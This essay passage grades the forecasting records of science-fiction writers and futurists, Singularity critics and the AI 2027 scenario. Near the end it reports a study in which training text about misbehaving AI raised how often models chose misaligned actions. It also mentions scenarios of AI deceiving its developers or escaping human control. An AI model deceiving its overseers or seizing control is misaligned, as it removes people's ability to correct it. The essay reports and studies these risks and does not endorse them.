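Even verdicts that seem clear can be disputed. Clarke wrote that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate a world away from their patients and every hospital could call on the best specialists. Arb marked this wrong and called remote surgery "rare and dodgy", but Big Issue magazine cites a similar remark Clarke made in 1964, about brain surgeons in Edinburgh, as an example of almost uncanny foresight. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed a gallbladder from a patient in Strasbourg by remote control. Clarke was right that remote surgery would become possible, but wrong that it would give every hospital access to the best specialists.

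Arb was more generous to Clarke about 3D printing. It marked as correct his idea of machines that would organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards", although ordinary 3D printers lay down plastic or metal and do not place single atoms. It also gave full marks to his remark that people should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for military robots, though it noted that the remark was "almost too vague to mean anything".

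Some wrong predictions were only early. Clarke's 1986 book said that engineers were working on "computers that program computers" and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb marked this wrong for 2019. By 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so a scorer who allowed seven more years would probably accept at least the first part.

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that people in 2014 would use the screen of a phone for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". The part about reading was a good guess, but Asimov didn't have to imagine the screen, because he was writing about the New York World's Fair, where the Bell telephone company was showing visitors a working picture phone. He also expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". Karnofsky's verdict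 is "Bingo". In 2014 NASA hoped to send people to Mars in the 2030s but had no approved mission to land them there, so a strict scorer would give Asimov half a point.

Spicer tested how much the scoring depends on the scorer. He had a language model extract and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. The model found 15 predictions and Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and seven of those ten got the same score. Because the model generally gave lower scores than Arb, Spicer had adjusted his instructions a few times to bring them closer, so the 70% agreement may overstate how well two independent scorers would agree.

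### Why another reviewer found the opposite

Karnofsky concludes that the Big Three's record is "fine", and calls them collectively mediocre but not clueless. The programmer Dan Luu, whose analysis Spicer cites in the debate over such scoring, judged futurists much more harshly. Luu took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every one of them had a poor record. He found that 7% of Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, compared with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. He could find only a few predictions by the designer Buckminster Fuller, and none was right.

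Luu looked at futurists who were famous for their predictions, whereas Karnofsky looked at the Big Three science-fiction writers, who made predictions on the side. Bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones, but a novelist can sell novels even if his forecasts are dull, so Asimov was under less pressure to make startling ones.

Luu and Arb also treated vagueness differently. Luu declined to give percentages for Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and the trend writer John Naisbitt, because most of what they said was too vague to score. Arb scored vague statements if it could find any reasonable reading of them, which probably raised Clarke's total.

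The standard for counting a prediction as correct matters even more. Kurzweil has said that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis broke this down as 115 correct and 12 "essentially correct" out of 147. Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and got an accuracy of 7%. The choice of people can't explain that gap, because both figures concern one man and largely the same claims.

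A high score doesn't necessarily show much foresight, either. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but explains that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made foolish ones. Asimov's 48% on difficult predictions could be the greater achievement. If a well-informed person in 1964 would have given each of those 21 predictions a 10% chance, about two should have come true, and ten did. But nobody collected such estimates at the time, and the people who rated the predictions' difficulty already knew what had happened.

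Karnofsky separates being wrong from being overconfident. His example is *The Year 2000* (1967), by the scenario planner Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. About 45% of its forecasts came true, but Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thinks that Kahn and Wiener presented them as 90 to 95% certain. The Brier score shows how much this matters. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event, so lower is better. A forecaster who is 95% sure every time and right 45% of the time scores

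0.45 × 0.05² + 0.55 × 0.95² ≈ 0.50.

The same forecaster would have had a Brier score of 0.25 by giving every prediction a 50% probability. Spicer thinks nobody should apply a Brier score to the Big Three, because they gave no probabilities. Their readers therefore cannot tell a firm belief from a passing thought.

Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only slightly, and did not study their own mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon be rising by more than a year. In the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years a year. The better forecasters, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, knew their subject deeply and talked to many other people who did. If Luu is right, a novelist's forecast should carry more weight when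 it is about a subject the novelist has worked in. Egan has admitted that popular science sometimes misled him, which is a good sign in a forecaster but makes some of his earlier guesses less valuable.

### The Singularity debate so far

Arb's study included none of the Singularity's critics, and it ended before most of them could be scored. Some of their statements have dates, however, and events have begun to test a few of these.

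| Who and when | What they said | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Wrong about thirty years, which ended in 2023. Not yet decided for 2030 |
| Egan, about 1998 | Conscious AI might take a century or more | Not yet decided, and there is no agreed test for consciousness |
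| Stross, 2011 | No takeoff, hard or soft; machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain" | Mostly right about what companies sell. Not yet decided about takeoff |
| Sterling, 2013 | "no major power group in our society is interested in provoking" a Singularity | Wrong as a forecast. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Naam, 2014 | A "huge lack of incentive" to build sentient AI with a will of its own | Right so far that leading companies do not sell AI as sentient. They had ample incentive to build very capable AI |
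| Robinson, 2015 | In *Aurora*, a character concludes that every habitable world is either alive and poisonous, or dead | Not yet decided, and probably not for centuries |
| Chiang, 2021 | The singularity "will probably never come" | Not yet decided |

Robinson's entry comes from a novel, so Arb would have excluded it, but Robinson has said that the book fairly sums up his views. Chiang's entry comes from the subtitle of his essay, and the wording may not be his because magazine editors often write subtitles.

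The table favours the critics in one respect. A forecast with a deadline can fail on a known date, as Good's did in 1978 and Yudkowsky's early one did in 2021, but a prediction of "never" has no deadline to miss. Chiang's statement could be refuted at any time but could not be proved right by any date, so it will look safe unless it is refuted.

Time that passes without a Singularity is still some evidence for him. Suppose that in 1993 someone gave Vinge's forecast a 50% chance of being true and spread that chance evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have gone by. The chance that Vinge was right falls to

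(0.5 × 4/26) / (0.5 × 4/26 + 0.5) ≈ 13%.

Judging Vinge's forecast only by the absence of a superintelligence leaves out the growth in what AI can do, which is strong evidence in the forecast's favor. In 1993, most people would have agreed that AI solving hundreds of open mathematical problems by 2026 would make his predicted window more plausible.

More specific claims are easier to judge. Naam was too pessimistic about protein folding, and Chiang about larger language models. Neither has yet been wrong about whether AI would improve itself without limit.

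### What other forecasters missed

Many professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

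Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he guessed 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average expert's guess, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames two errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow part of the way back to its old rate. He also overlooked how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but if scores are doubling at a steady rate, the next steps are 8%, 16% and 32%.

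The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

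This is a problem for Karnofsky as well as for the sceptics. He expected modern AI forecasts to be more accurate than the Big Three's because they draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and thousands of hours of work. But on this question, the survey's predicted date was nearly thirty years too late.

Todd's ranking supports only limited conclusions. All of his questions depend on how fast AI improves, so a group that underestimated progress on one was likely to underestimate it on the rest, which makes the 18 months closer to one test than to a dozen independent ones. Company leaders also have a financial motive to promise fast progress, and forecasters with that bias look skilled whenever progress is fast. Todd thinks forecasters were right about some things. Most of them, including him, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

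Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The one bad miss was a cybersecurity test, on which AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Forecasters could evidently follow the trend for a year, but this became harder in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its author's mid-January predictions for the year, about how long a software task AI could complete, was already clearly too conservative by early March.

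### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, tries to combine forecasting with fiction. It describes an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its coding and then its research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters spent nearly a year on the predictions, then had the essayist Scott Alexander rewrite them in an engaging style. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the result "rigorously researched science fiction".

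Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, rejects the comparison with science fiction. He told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says that a fully worked-out story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but that he finds it valuable anyway. His co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. They included the detail because vague statements, though more often true, give people less to examine.

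People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He predicted that models would reason step by step before answering, that training runs would cost $100 million and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the story could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. That is a success, but an unknown number of other people have written stories about the future of AI, and readers heard about this one because it turned out well.

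Readers can grade *AI 2027* for accuracy, unlike *Accelerando*, because the scenario gives figures for revenue, computing power and test scores on specific dates. Its writers have checked these figures several times.

| Date of check | Speed of events compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% |
| August 2026 | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | AI's own contribution to research speed is five months ahead |

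AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains the February figure. If events move at 65% of the scenario's speed, an event the scenario places 21 months after April 2025 should instead happen after 32 months. The scenario's 2027 takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Most of the descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including coding agents that were useful but unreliable, but the group admits that some of these were easy to predict and one was already true when it published the scenario. In the scenario,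 OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months, but the real race was much closer.

By August the scenario looked better on speed, but AI Futures Project found a clear error in its politics. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but nothing like this seems to have happened. The largest numerical error was in how much public attention AI would get. Like the Big Three, the group did better on technology than on society. Todd adds that the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual revenue was around $65 billion.

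The November result depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In February, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the easier step of automating all coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

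This group publishes its mistakes and is right to revise its forecasts when the evidence changes, but such large swings in nine months show how little evidence supports the date. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of only 1.3, which would put the scenario well ahead of events again. The group also grades its own predictions. The dates have not yet arrived for the parts of the story that made it famous, in which AI becomes superintelligent and people either lose control of it or narrowly keep it.

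### When readers make a prediction come true

Science-fiction writers often influence the events they predict, although everyone who scores predictions in this way assumes that forecasters do not. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release atomic energy, and "atomic bombs" later destroy the world's great cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year.

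Szilard said he had regarded the book as mere fiction, so it may not have given him the idea. But he also said that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because of Wells, and that he kept his patent secret for this reason. Wells had learned about radioactivity from a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. The match between novel and history therefore has at least three possible causes: Wells's foresight, his influence on Szilard, and the physics that both men had read. Arb's scores for the Big Three do not distinguish between such causes, and many engineers grew up reading Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

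Forecasts of the Singularity may also help bring it about. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. If a superintelligence appears before 2030, Vinge will have been right about the date, but some of the credit would belong to readers who believed him and went to work on it. Stross similarly complains that billionaires build what they read about when they were young. Such influence would make Vinge's correct date weaker evidence of foresight, though it would not refute his argument that somebody would always take the next step.

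Fiction can shape language models more directly than it shapes other technology, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including novels in which AI deceives people and seizes power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable values, small by current standards, on text that varied in how much of it was about AI and in whether the AI behaved well or badly. They then measured how often each model chose a misaligned action, one that went against what people would want.

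Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, reducing the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them. The extra documents were synthetic text written for the experiment, so the result does not show how much harm *The Terminator* or any other real story has done. It also does not show that the largest models, which go through far more of that later training, respond as strongly.

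Even so, the experiment makes it harder to score the predictions in any story about AI. If a model lies to its developers as a novel described, the novelist may have understood something about machines that pursue goals, or the model may have picked up the behaviour from novels. To tell which, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the stories, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale. The answer would affect the novelist's reputation more than the danger, since an AI that learned deception from fiction would still be deceiving people. If the stories were the cause, an easy precaution could be to give models more to read about machines that behave well.
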